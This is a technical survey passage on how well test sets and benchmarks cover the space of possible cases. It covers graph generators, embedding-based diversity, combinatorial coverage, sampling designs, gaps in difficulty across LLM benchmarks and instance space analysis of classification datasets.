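Chen's team avoided the unknown denominator by using their full list of 274,668 nine-node graphs, each measured on ten properties. Even this list could fill at most 0.003 percent of the cells in a grid with ten bins per property, so a small share of filled cells doesn't always mean that anything is missing.

Chen and colleagues compared generators by their bounding boxes in a 2018 version of their work, and later added convex hulls. For the hulls, they sampled about 2,750 graphs from each generator, equal to 1 percent of the full list. Hulls are slow to compute in many dimensions, so they left two of the ten properties out of this comparison, both of which measure how many nodes or edges one must remove to disconnect a graph.

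Two of the generators in the comparison produce Erdős–Rényi random graphs, one with the edge probability p fixed at 1/2 and the other with p drawn at random. The geometric generator places nodes at random in a space and links those that are close together. Watts–Strogatz starts with a ring of nodes linked to their neighbors and adds random shortcuts. Barabási–Albert, like CABAM, adds nodes one at a time and produces a graph with hubs.

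| Generator | Bounding box, ten properties | Convex hull, eight properties |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 83.87% | 14.78% |
| Random graph, varied density | 90.83% | 11.96% |
| Watts–Strogatz | 22.04% | 1.25% |
| Random graph, fixed density | 0.98% | 0.81% |
| Barabási–Albert | 0.10% | 0.11% |

The geometric and varied-density generators score far higher than the others on both measures, but which of the two scores higher depends on the measure. Watts–Strogatz scores 22 times as high as the fixed-density generator on the box but only 1.5 times as high on the hull. Some of these differences between the measures may come from the different numbers of properties or from different sample sizes.

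The hull scores make coverage look worse than it is because small gaps in each direction compound across eight dimensions. A region that is 77 percent as long as the whole in every direction has about 12 percent of its volume (0.77⁸). By the same calculation, the fixed-density generator's score of 0.81 percent corresponds to 55 percent of the length in each direction.

The other measures in the study had practical problems too. The full list contains almost 38 billion pairs of graphs, so Chen's team estimated its diameter from random subsets. Some estimates were smaller than the diameter of a generator's sample, which is impossible for the true values. The team also tried multiplying the spreads of the data along its main directions. This measure is fast to compute and less sensitive to outliers than a hull, but it depends on how densely the graphs cluster as well as how far they extend.

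The fixed-density generator was the most representative of the five, matching the full list as well as a uniform sample from that list did, and its coverage was poor as a result. Only 90 of the 274,668 graphs have five or fewer edges or 31 or more, so a perfectly representative 1 percent sample would contain about one of them. With p drawn at random, a sample of that size would contain about 890 graphs this sparse or dense, which expands the hull but overrepresents them.

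An evaluator can resolve part of this conflict by generating graphs that cover the parameter space and weighting each result by how common that kind of graph is in the target distribution. This is less efficient, because about a third of the varied-density sample would have almost no effect on the weighted average.

Representativeness scores can also be misleading. The Barabási–Albert generator ranked second on representativeness but last on coverage. The two scores behind the representativeness ranking treat the data as normally distributed and compare only means and covariances, so a generator can do well on them while missing many kinds of graph.

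A generator can also cover a volume poorly while covering individual graphs well. Chen's team drew 12,346 eight-node graphs at p = 1/2, as many as there are structurally different graphs of that size. The sample contained 7,004 distinct combinations of the ten properties, or about 57 percent of all that exist. Drawing graphs uniformly from the full list, with repeats allowed, would have reached about 63 percent. The generator missed the rare extremes, which take up much of the volume but account for few of the graphs.

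Chen and colleagues found three different graphs with nine nodes and ten edges that have the same values for all ten properties. Each has an average path length of 2.11 and no triangles. A test set that contains one of them gets the same coverage score as a test set that contains all three.

### Coverage in an embedding space

The properties to measure are less obvious for a coding problem or an exam question. Researchers often use an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings of 768 numbers to compare sets of programming problems.

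Let p be the distribution of an existing set of problems in the embedding space and q the distribution of a new set. Garg's team defined the novelty of the new set as the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

∫ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)] dx,

which is large when new problems are common in places where old ones are rare. They defined the diversity of a set as its entropy,

−∫ p(x) log p(x) dx,

which is highest when the problems are spread evenly over the space.

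Entropy doesn't depend on where the gaps are. Suppose the space is a line from 0 to 1. Problems spread evenly over the whole line have an entropy of 0, and problems spread evenly over the lower half have an entropy of log ½, or −0.69. If the problems between 0.25 and 0.5 are shifted to between 0.75 and 1, the entropy is still −0.69, but the bounding box score rises from 50 to 100 percent. Novelty is an even worse measure of coverage, since a hundred near-copies of one strange problem could score as very novel, and so could a hundred lines of gibberish.

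Nobody knows p and q exactly, so Garg and colleagues estimated novelty from distances. For new problem i, let νᵢ be the distance to its fourth-nearest old problem and ρᵢ the distance to its fourth-nearest new one. With n old problems, m new ones and d dimensions, the estimate is

(d/m) Σ log(νᵢ/ρᵢ) + log[n/(m − 1)].

The divergence estimate was negative when the team compared part of a collection from the practice site LeetCode with the whole collection, although true divergence is never negative. They argue that nobody would need such a comparison in practice. The entropy estimate makes larger sets look less diverse because neighbors in them are closer together, so the team compared random samples of equal size.

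Such estimates are also unreliable in hundreds of dimensions. Garg and colleagues recommend first compressing the embeddings to between 8 and 12 dimensions, and warn that all the sets in a comparison must go through the same compression. Scores from different studies therefore can't be compared.

The results mostly matched expectations. For example, a set of simple, repetitive Python problems was less diverse than the LeetCode collection. The exception was a group of math problems from the contest site Codeforces, which had no lower entropy than the full collection containing them. A subset can't cover more than the whole, so entropy measures how evenly problems are spread rather than how much they cover.

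### Pairs and triples of values

Software testers also have far too many combinations to try, so they often measure how many pairs or triples of parameter values their tests cover, which is practical even with many parameters. Ten parameters with five possible values each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, but only 1,125 pairs of values (45 pairs of parameters, with 25 pairs of values for each). Every test covers 45 of these pairs. A hundred random tests would cover about 98 percent of the pairs and 55 percent of the 15,000 triples, but only 0.001 percent of the full combinations.

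Testing combinations of only a few parameters at a time is sensible if failures depend on only a few parameters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports that one or two factors trigger most software failures and that it has never seen a failure that involved more than six. If no failure involves more than t factors, testing every combination of t values is, NIST argues, in some sense equivalent to testing everything. A set of tests that includes all these combinations is called a covering array. For n parameters with v values each, its size grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, so adding parameters requires relatively few extra tests, while moving from pairs to triples multiplies the number of tests by roughly v.

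An evaluator can also use the idea to grade an existing test set. Its t-way combinatorial coverage is the share of possible t-value combinations that it contains. A stricter measure is the share of parameter pairs for which the tests include every combination of values. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes four tests of four yes-or-no parameters. Every pair of parameters had at least half of its combinations covered, but only two of the six pairs had all of them covered, so the strict score is 33 percent. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei also graded 7,489 tests for spacecraft software with 82 parameters. The engineers had not designed the tests for combinatorial coverage, but 82 percent of the pairs had every combination covered, and about 98 percent had at least three quarters covered.

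Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the measure to machine learning, where the evaluator often wants to compare two datasets with each other instead of with everything possible. If S is the set of combinations in the training data and T the set in the test data, the set difference coverage is

|T \ S| / |T|,

the share of test combinations that never occur in training. Despite its name, a high value indicates a gap.

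In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, its average brightness in four bands, and which of 25 regions it fell into when another network compressed the image.

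As the rotation increased from 0 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 99 to 17 percent, and the share of pairs in the upright images that were missing from the rotated images rose from 0 to 28 percent. Cody and colleagues concluded that coverage correlates with error, but rotation changes many things at once. The opposite measure, the share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from the upright ones, seems more relevant to whether the network has seen similar data, but it had no clear trend. It was 7 percent both at 15 degrees, where accuracy was 95 percent, and at 75 degrees, where accuracy was 20 percent.

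Comparing images at the same angle gives stronger evidence. At 45 degrees, the network correctly classified 49 percent of the images whose pairs had all occurred in the upright images, but only 18 percent of those with at least one new pair. The result still depends on the choice of factors. Coverage did not correlate with error in early experiments without the compressed-image regions, because rotation barely affects the other factors.

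Li and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and errors on natural inputs, and Cody's team presented their own results as a refutation. But both findings could be right, because Li's team measured which neurons inside a network the test inputs activated, while Cody's team measured coverage of the data itself. It is unclear how well the rule that errors usually depend on only a few factors carries over from ordinary software to trained networks, whose errors may depend on many features of an image together.

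Several groups have used combinations to find or prevent gaps in coverage. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish developed efficient ways to search a dataset for combinations of categories that it doesn't adequately cover. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* uses experts' descriptions of the situations a vision system must handle to compute a list of test images that covers the required combinations.

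### More than one example of each combination

Combinatorial coverage counts a combination as covered once it appears in one case. One case is enough to expose a software fault that occurs whenever the combination does, but a trained model may succeed on one case and fail on a very similar one. Even with ten cases per combination, the standard error of the accuracy for each combination can be as high as 16 percentage points.

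How often each combination appears in the training data can also affect performance. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of training data in which some combinations were much more common than others. This imbalance sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect.

A measure from September 2026 lets the evaluator require several examples. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, divide the space into groups, each a combination of one value per factor. If n(g) is the number of examples in group g and k is the number wanted, their score is equivalent to

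Coverage(k) = average over all groups of min(n(g)/k, 1).

Suppose four groups have 5, 2, 1 and 0 examples. With k = 1, three groups are covered and the score is 0.75. With k = 4, the groups contribute 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the score is their average, 0.44. Each group's contribution is capped at 1, so extra examples in the first group don't make up for the empty one.

Truong's team applied the measure to prompts that social workers in US schools might send to a chatbot. The social workers helped list the relevant people, classroom behaviors and interpretations. When a language model received this list and three sample prompts, the 100 prompts it wrote covered 23 percent of the groups. When it received only the samples and a short description of the field, its prompts covered 16 percent. The team used k = 1, which makes the score the share of groups filled, because a higher k would have pushed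 the weaker method's score close to zero.

The gain in coverage may be smaller than it looks, because some of it may come from putting more into each prompt. One prompt can mention several people and behaviors, so a longer prompt can fill more groups. The prompts based on the experts' list were longer, and the social workers found them more complex.

The labels were also less reliable for the weaker method. A language model decided which factors each prompt contained. Among three such judges, pairs agreed on at least one label for 94 percent of the prompts based on the experts' list, but for only 30 percent of the weaker method's prompts. The weaker method's score of 16 percent is therefore uncertain too.

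The formula gives every group equal weight, even those a social worker would rarely meet. Truong and colleagues suggest that future versions could set k for each group according to its expected frequency. They measure diversity separately because a dataset could fill every group with prompts written from the same template.

### Choosing the generator's settings

When the number of datasets is limited, good coverage depends on where the evaluator places them. A grid tries every combination of a few values per parameter. Random sampling draws each setting independently. Latin hypercube sampling is also random, but it guarantees an even spread along each parameter. For 25 datasets, it divides each parameter's range into 25 equal strips and puts exactly one dataset in each strip. It shuffles the strips separately for each parameter, so one dataset might get strip 3 for noise and strip 17 for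 size.

With two parameters and 25 datasets, a five-by-five grid leaves no large gaps, but it tries only five values of each parameter. If one parameter is the noise level, an evaluator looking for the level at which one method overtakes another would have results at only five levels. Random and Latin hypercube samples both provide 25 different noise levels. If the noise range is divided into 25 equal strips, a random sample leaves 36 percent of them empty on average, while a Latin hypercube sample leaves none empty.

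Grids quickly become impractical as parameters are added. With ten parameters, a grid with only two values for each requires 1,024 datasets. An evaluator limited to 25 datasets could run a five-by-five grid on two parameters and hold the other eight fixed. The table compares this design with others, with each parameter's range divided into five levels. The figures for the two random designs are averages.

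| Design | Datasets | Single levels covered | Pairs of levels covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid on two parameters | 25 | 36% | 12% |
| One parameter at a time | 41 | 100% | 36% |
| Random | 25 | 99.6% | 64% |
| Latin hypercube | 25 | 100% | 71% |

GraphWorld changed one parameter at a time in two of its modes. Here, that method takes more datasets than random sampling and covers far fewer pairs of parameter values. A covering array would include all 1,125 pairs, but it needs more than 25 datasets.

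A Latin hypercube doesn't guarantee even coverage of pairs of parameters. The shuffled values of noise and size could line up, so that both rise together and the evaluator can't separate their effects. To reduce this risk, evaluators often generate many Latin hypercubes and keep the one with the weakest correlations between parameters or the widest spacing between points. Random sampling is easier to extend, because the evaluator can stop or add datasets at any time without spoiling the design. With a million datasets, as in GraphWorld's random mode, the advantage of a Latin hypercube mostly disappears.

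All of these designs spread out the parameters, but the properties of the generated data may still bunch together. In the nine-node study, Chen and colleagues drew the Barabási–Albert generator's parameter m, the number of links each new node makes, evenly from 1 to 8. The resulting graph has (9 − m) × m edges, so m = 1 and m = 8 both give 8 edges, and m = 4 and m = 5 both give 20. Covering every value of m therefore produced only four of the 37 possible edge counts.

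## What gaps in coverage hide

Poor coverage matters to an evaluator when it leads to wrong conclusions. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculated how far it can mislead someone who compares two models or tracks one model's progress. They give each question a difficulty z between 0 and 1 and write s(z) for a model's average performance on questions of that difficulty. The model's score on n questions is then

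[s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)] / n.

A benchmark score averages performance over the difficulties that happen to be in the benchmark. If most questions are easy, the score mostly reflects performance on easy questions. If no question has a difficulty between 0.6 and 0.8, the model's performance in that range doesn't affect the score.

Noise corresponds to the difficulty z in the earlier two-method example, so it is a convenient check on the theory. In that example, method A scores 0.9 − 0.4z, method B always scores 0.7, and the benchmark has datasets at z = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

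### When the benchmark and the target differ

Let a model's lead be its score minus its rival's. The benchmark lead averages this over the benchmark's questions, and the target lead averages it over the target distribution. Sun and colleagues proved that

|benchmark lead − target lead| ≤ L × W.

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of difficulty. If each distribution is sand spread along the difficulty axis, W is the smallest average distance the sand must move to turn one distribution into the other. L is the Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast the lead changes with difficulty. Moving a grain of sand changes the lead at its position by at most L times the distance moved, so the average lead differs between the two distributions by at most L × W.

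In the example, A's lead is 0.2 − 0.4z, so L is 0.4. If the target is an even spread from 0 to 1, the average distance the weight moves is smallest when the third at 0.1 is spread over the lowest third of the range, the third at 0.2 over the middle third and the third at 0.3 over the top third. That distance is 0.31, which gives a bound of 0.124. A leads by 0.12 on the benchmark and by 0 on the target, so the distortion is 0.12. The distortion is slightly below the bound because a little of the weight at 0.1 moves toward cleaner data, which offsets some of the other moves.

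If a method's lead on the target is larger than L × W, that method must also lead on the benchmark. Suppose nine in ten of a user's datasets have a noise level of 0.2 and the rest have 0.8. The distance from the benchmark, W, is now 0.107, and the bound, L × W, is 0.043. A's lead for this user is 0.096, which is above the bound, so A is certain to lead on the three-dataset benchmark too.

This guarantee is hard to use in practice. An evaluator can calculate W from the difficulties alone, but estimating L requires scores from the whole range, including the parts the benchmark leaves out. Random variation in the scores also widens the bound, by about 0.09 at 95 percent confidence when two models each answer 30 questions 32 times.

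### Why an even spread is the cautious default

Evaluators often have no target distribution. Sun and colleagues recommend that they then weight all difficulties equally, and prove that this is the safest choice in the worst case. Suppose an evaluator knows that one model's lead averages 0.1 over the range of difficulties, but not where the lead occurs. Equal weights give a result of 0.1 wherever it is. Any other weights could understate the lead, because it might be concentrated at difficulties that get less than their share of the weight. For example, if the lead were 0.5 on the hardest fifth of the range and zero elsewhere, giving that fifth only a tenth of the weight would reduce the result to 0.05.

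This reasoning no longer applies when the evaluator knows the real mix. For the user whose data are mostly at 0.2, equal weighting makes A and B look tied, although A leads by 0.096. The three-dataset benchmark, which shows A ahead by 0.12, is a better guide.

Equal weighting also depends on the scale. If researchers recorded noise as z² instead of z, an even spread over the new scale would put more weight on noisy data, and B would lead by 0.067 even though neither the methods nor the data had changed. An even spread is therefore neutral only relative to a chosen scale, and no scale for difficulty is obviously correct.

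### Improvements that a benchmark cannot detect

The largest gap is the longest stretch of the difficulty axis without a question, including any stretch below the easiest question or above the hardest. In the two-method example, the largest gap runs from 0.3 to 1, a length of 0.7.

Suppose the developers of method A raise its score by 0.2 at every noise level above 0.5. A now does at least as well as B everywhere, and its average over the range rises from 0.7 to 0.8, but its benchmark score is still 0.82. Repeating the test would not reveal the improvement, because the old and new versions perform identically on all three datasets.

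Sun and colleagues turned this into a theorem about tests for improvement. Suppose the evaluator accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If an improvement may be confined to an interval no wider than the largest gap between questions, no test can guarantee more than a 5 percent chance of detecting it, however many times the model answers each question. That is no better than ignoring the data and announcing an improvement at random 5 percent of the time. If the interval is wider than the largest gap, at least one question must fall inside it, and with enough repetitions the chance of detection approaches 100 percent.

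Detecting a gain can still take many attempts. The test in the proof checks every question separately because the average score barely moves when only one question is affected. With 30 questions, a 20-point gain on one of them raises the average by 0.7 points. To guarantee a 95 percent chance of detecting that gain, the formula in the proof requires about 900 attempts at every question, both before and after training. A sharper test would need fewer, but closing the gaps in a benchmark doesn't by itself make it sensitive to local improvements.

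### Gaps in 25 benchmarks

To look for these problems in real benchmarks, Sun's team needed a difficulty for every question. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimates the test takers' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. In the simplest version, a test taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

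1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

The chance of a correct answer is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, and 73 percent when ability is one unit higher. For multiple-choice questions, the team added the chance of guessing correctly.

For 21 of the benchmarks, the team ran 12 language models of very different sizes on each question 4 to 32 times. For four benchmarks of agent tasks, such as fixing software, they used existing results from 15 to 66 models. They then rescaled the difficulties so that the easiest question in each benchmark was at 0 and the hardest at 1.

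Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a Wasserstein distance of at least 0.10 from an even spread. ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, had the largest distance (0.178), followed by MATH-500 (0.164) and MBPP+, a set of programming problems (0.163). Eight benchmarks had a largest gap of at least 0.10. The last column of the table gives the average largest gap for the same number of questions scattered at random between the easiest and the hardest.

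| Benchmark | Questions | Largest gap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 (contest math) | 40 | 0.217 | 0.109 |
| AIME24 (contest math) | 30 | 0.179 | 0.137 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.165 | 0.035 |
| AIME25 (contest math) | 30 | 0.158 | 0.137 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | 50 | 0.149 | 0.091 |
| BBH, five objects (logic puzzles) | 250 | 0.128 | 0.024 |
| AIME26 (contest math) | 30 | 0.119 | 0.137 |
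| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 0.113 | 0.099 |

The gaps in the three AIME tests are about as large as chance would produce with 30 questions. A chance gap can hide as much as any other, but adding questions may be enough to fill it. The gaps in HumanEval and the logic puzzles are about five times as large as chance would produce, so their questions cluster at certain difficulty levels.

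Adding more questions of the same kind does not fix a mismatch. ScienceQA has 4,241 questions and a largest gap of 0.045, but it has the highest mismatch of the 25 benchmarks. HumanEval was the only benchmark to reach 0.10 on both measures.

The rescaling also hides gaps outside the range the datasets cover. In the two-method example, it would move the datasets from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0, 0.5 and 1. The mismatch would fall from 0.31 to 0.14, and the empty stretch from 0.3 to 1 would disappear. The study therefore can't show whether a benchmark lacks hard questions, only whether there are gaps between the questions it has.

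Sun's team also tested whether mismatch affects rankings. For each of eight math benchmarks, they kept a subset of questions with more evenly spread difficulties and compared the resulting ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93, while removing questions at random left it almost unchanged. More than half of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, and three benchmarks did not improve. MATH-500 had the highest mismatch of the eight, yet its original ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the others. The models differed greatly in ability, so most of their ranks would be hard to change, and a comparison of closely matched models would be a more sensitive test.

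### How local are real improvements?

The gap theorem allows any performance curve, including one that jumps by 20 points at one difficulty and drops back at another. A gap can hide less if the curve is smoother. Suppose a model's gain changes with difficulty at a rate of at most L and is zero on the questions at both edges of a gap of width G. Its gain in the middle of the gap can be at most LG/2, which adds at most LG²/4 to its average over the whole range. With L = 1 and the AMC23 gap of 0.217, these limits are 11 points in the middle and 1.2 points on average.

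A gap at the end of the range can hide more, because a question limits the curve on only one side. The hidden gain can reach LG at the far end and LG²/2 on average. For the gap of 0.7 in the two-method example, with L = 0.4, these limits are 28 points and 9.8 points. The rescaling in the 25-benchmark study removes this kind of gap.

There is some evidence that performance changes smoothly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, rated questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science each question demands. According to the paper, the success of 15 language models falls along an S-shaped curve as demands rise. But they fitted curves of that shape to averages at a few demand levels, so they could have missed a narrow bump or dip.

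Item response theory in its simplest form makes the stronger assumption that a model with higher ability has a better chance on every question, so the curves of two models never cross. If this were exactly true, mismatch could never reverse a ranking, and no model could improve at only some difficulties. Sun and colleagues' warnings therefore matter only to the extent that real models depart from the statistical model used to estimate the difficulties.

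Real models do depart from it by varying amounts. The team compared pairs of models on individual questions and counted how often the model that was stronger overall did worse. This happened in 4 percent of comparisons on AIME24 and 26 percent on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Chance probably explains part of the difference, since each model tried each MedQA question only 4 times and each AIME24 question 32 times.

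Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They sorted the questions in each of six datasets by difficulty, split them into ten equal groups, trained a language model on one group and tested it on the other nine. The largest gains were usually on groups of similar difficulty. Gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew and sometimes turned into losses. Improvements can therefore be local, but because they fade gradually, the worst case, in which a large gain is hidden entirely inside a narrow gap in coverage, is less likely.

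Sun's team tried to produce improvements that a benchmark would miss. They trained three models, each to improve near a gap in one test (AIME24, AIME25 or AIME26), and ran each test 32 times before and after training. The number of correct answers rose by only 1, 10 and 2 out of 960 on each test, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The team then used their BenchFill program to write one question from inside each gap. With that question added, the improvement became significant on all three tests.

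Nearly all of the change came from the added questions, on which the models gained 23, 27 and 32 correct answers out of 32. One model went from never solving its new question to always solving it, while hardly changing on the other 30. The experiment confirms that a test can miss a large change. However, a single question can't show whether a model improved across a range of difficulty or learned to solve one type of problem. Several new questions on different topics, all at the same difficulty, would help show which happened.

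### Difficulty depends on the models

In these studies, a question's difficulty depends on which models are tested. *RankLLM* (2026) ranks models by weighting questions according to difficulty, which it treats as a result of which models succeed and which fail. Zhou and colleagues object that estimates from item response theory depend so heavily on the chosen models and benchmarks that they quickly go out of date.

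The difficulty estimates seem stable among similar models. When Sun's team left out one of their 12 models at a time, the new estimates correlated with the old ones at 0.99 on average. Kordi and colleagues estimated difficulties from thousands of older models, and newer models from the Qwen3 family also did steadily worse as the groups of questions got harder. Neither check covers a model that answers almost everything correctly. An evaluator needs harder questions for such a model, and the gaps between existing questions hardly matter.

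Translation can also change which questions are hard. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) measured how similar the order of difficulty is across language versions of a benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 1. MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems, scored 0.54. Questions that fill a gap in difficulty in the English version may therefore leave a gap in another language.

Human judgment of a question's difficulty is a poor substitute for testing models on it. Kordi and colleagues found little or no correlation between their difficulty estimates and most human-based measures, such as a question's school grade. An evaluator who tries to fill a gap at moderate difficulty with questions that people find moderately hard could easily leave it unfilled.

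Even when the order of difficulty is clear, the spacing between questions is partly a matter of convention. If every model tries every question equally often and cannot guess, the one-parameter model puts questions in the same order as their plain failure rates but spaces them differently. For a single model, failure rates of 90 and 95 percent are almost twice as far apart on the one-parameter scale as 50 and 60 percent. Measuring gaps in failure rates would therefore give different sizes and might make a different gap the largest.

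### More than one kind of difficulty

Describing questions only by their difficulty treats all equally difficult questions as interchangeable. Suppose a model leads its rival by 0.1 on recall questions and trails by 0.1 on reasoning questions, whatever their difficulty. If four fifths of the benchmark tests recall and four fifths of the target tests reasoning, the model leads by 0.06 on the benchmark and trails by 0.06 on the target. This can happen even when the two sets of questions have identical distributions of difficulty, which makes W zero. The mismatch theorem doesn't rule out this distortion because it assumes that the lead depends only on difficulty.

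Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, found a mild version of this problem. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Using answers from 1,000 models, they estimated one ability for science, technology and math and another for all other subjects. The two abilities were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.965, but choosing the top 50 models by total score would still miss about 22 percent of the models best suited to science and math.

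Safety tests may combine more distinct traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analyzed HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and found that a single underlying trait could not explain the results. Models behaved especially differently when asked to reproduce copyrighted text.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026), however, suggests that one ability may be enough to describe language models, because they all first learn to predict internet text. Sun's team also used a single ability, after most of their attempts to fit two or three did not produce stable estimates. This is weak evidence for a single ability, since most of the benchmarks had results from only 12 models.

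Leaving out whole subjects sometimes makes little difference to overall rankings. In *SimBA*, Subramani, Gomez and Diab (2025) looked for small groups of datasets that could stand in for a full benchmark, requiring a correlation of at least 0.95 with the models' overall win rates. One of MMLU's 58 datasets was enough, but BIG-bench Lite, a more varied collection, needed 21 of its 74. A user who cares about an omitted subject could still choose the wrong model.

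The mismatch theorem also holds for several axes if the evaluator can specify a target distribution over combinations of demands and measure the distance between any two combinations, because the argument about moving sand works in any number of dimensions.

Gaps are much harder to close with several axes, because the combinations multiply quickly. Zhou and colleagues used 18 scales. Dividing each into just low and high gives 262,144 combinations, far more than the 16,108 questions in their collection of 20 benchmarks.

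A benchmark can have these gaps even if it covers the full range of each axis. Suppose its questions range from easy to difficult reasoning and from common to obscure knowledge, but every question that requires difficult reasoning also requires obscure knowledge. A model that got better at difficult reasoning about familiar facts might show no gain, because it would still lack the knowledge to answer those questions.

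## Generating test cases to fill chosen gaps

Generating cases at random might never fill a gap that requires an unusual combination of properties. Several research groups instead choose the location first and then search for a case that fits. Kate Smith-Miles and her colleagues in Melbourne developed one such method for datasets, called instance space analysis. Newer systems use language models to write exam questions or optimization problems for chosen gaps.

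### A map of datasets

In 1976, John Rice proposed using a problem's measurable properties to predict which algorithm would solve it best. In *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*, Smith-Miles and Muñoz extend his framework by mapping datasets. The evaluator measures many properties of each dataset, keeps those that help predict how well each method does, and uses them to project the datasets onto a plane. The evaluator then marks the area where each method does well, called its footprint, and generates new datasets for the empty areas. If the new datasets show that other properties matter, the evaluator redraws the map and repeats the process.

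In *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing*, Neelofar, Smith-Miles and colleagues (2023) compared six programs that write software tests, using about 1,100 pieces of code. The programs had similar average scores, but their footprints revealed different strengths and weaknesses.

Muñoz and colleagues mapped 235 classification datasets, including 210 from the UCI repository that Salzberg criticized. They ran ten common classifiers on each at default settings. To choose properties for the map, they started with 509 candidates and altered six small datasets in ways that should change their difficulty, such as making the classes easier to separate with a straight line. They recorded which properties changed, added others from earlier studies, and dropped those that overlapped heavily or correlated weakly with error rates.

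Ten properties remained, including the share of cases on the boundary between classes. A statistical model could use these ten to predict whether a classifier's error rate on a dataset would exceed 20 percent. Its predictions were correct 84 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the classifier.

A dataset's position z on the plane is a weighted sum of its properties, z = Af, where f is the list of ten properties and A holds the weights. Muñoz's team chose the weights to minimize the total, over all datasets, of

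‖f − Bz‖² + ‖y − Cz‖²,

where y is the list of ten error rates, and B and C are further weights that estimate the properties and the error rates from the position. Principal component analysis, a standard way to flatten data, considers only the first term. The second term arranges the datasets so that, as far as possible, error rates change steadily across the plane. This worked well for the nearest-neighbor classifier, for which position explained 81 percent of the variation in error rates. For quadratic discriminant analysis, which separates classes with curved boundaries, it explained only 37 percent.

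### Easy datasets and empty areas

The team counted a result as good if its error rate was at most 20 percent. To draw a footprint, they joined neighboring datasets into triangles and kept the densely populated ones in which at least 75 percent of results were good. The decision tree J48 had the largest footprint, covering 63.7 percent of the area that the datasets span, and quadratic discriminant analysis had the smallest, covering 8.5 percent.

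At least half the classifiers did well in 52.3 percent of the area, and at least half did badly in 19.7 percent. The remaining 28 percent had too few datasets, or results that were too mixed, to count as either.

The data rarely showed which classifier was best. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, had the lowest error throughout 15.9 percent of the area. Four of the ten classifiers had no such region, and the regions of the other six together cover at most 34 percent of the area. Muñoz's team concluded that the datasets were not diverse enough to separate the classifiers, but acknowledged that the classifiers might really be similar at default settings, or that the ten properties might miss what distinguishes them.

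The map also had large empty areas. On one isolated dataset near the top, only J48 did well, while all ten classifiers did badly on the datasets nearest to it. One result is not enough evidence that J48 suits that kind of data.

The team added 247 real datasets of similar size from OpenML, another public repository, though they already had 49 of them. Most fell in areas that were already covered, but several filled an empty corner. It therefore makes sense to search other repositories for datasets before generating new ones.

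### Adjusting a distribution until its sample fits

To make a dataset for a chosen location, Muñoz's team drew cases from a Gaussian mixture, which combines several bell-shaped clouds of points. The program starts with random clouds, draws a dataset and measures its ten properties. It then adjusts the clouds to reduce the mean squared difference between these properties and their target values, and repeats this up to about 10,000 times.

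When each case has four measurements, describing a cloud takes 14 numbers, four for its center and ten for its spread and tilt. Nine clouds therefore give the program 126 numbers to adjust. The program uses the same random seed for every draw, so any change in the properties comes from adjusting the clouds, not chance.

As a test, the team tried to copy Iris, a dataset with four measurements of each of 150 flowers from three species. They made ten copies meant to match all ten properties and ten meant to match only the position on the plane. The classifiers' error rates on the copies differed from those on Iris by an average of 3.0 percentage points.

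That is a large difference, because the average error rate on Iris was only 3.2 percent. The rankings also changed. Linear discriminant analysis, which separates classes with straight boundaries, had the lowest error rate of the ten classifiers on Iris (1.3 percent) but the second-highest on the copies (8 percent). Some copies were poor matches, and error rates generally differed more for worse matches.

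A follow-up, *Generating custom classification datasets by targeting the instance space* (Muñoz and Smith-Miles, 2017), got closer by allowing ten times as many attempts. Average error rates differed from those on Iris by 1.0 point for copies made to match all ten properties and by 1.5 points for copies made to match the position. Unlike the earlier 3.0-point difference, these figures compare averages over ten copies, so differences in opposite directions partly cancel.

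The original program could generate only numerical data. The follow-up added categorical variables, such as blood type, and showed how much about a dataset its position on the plane leaves out. The table gives average error rates for two sets of ten datasets, all generated to have the same position as Iris.

| Classifier | Iris | Numerical datasets | Categorical datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 1.3% | 3.0% | 42.4% |
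| Quadratic discriminant | 1.8% | 0.6% | 66.2% |
| Nearest neighbor | 4.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

On the categorical datasets, quadratic discriminant analysis did about as badly as random guessing among three classes, while random forests made almost no errors. An evaluator who saw only the map would think these datasets were interchangeable with Iris. The map reduces ten properties to two coordinates, so datasets at the same point can still differ in the other eight dimensions.

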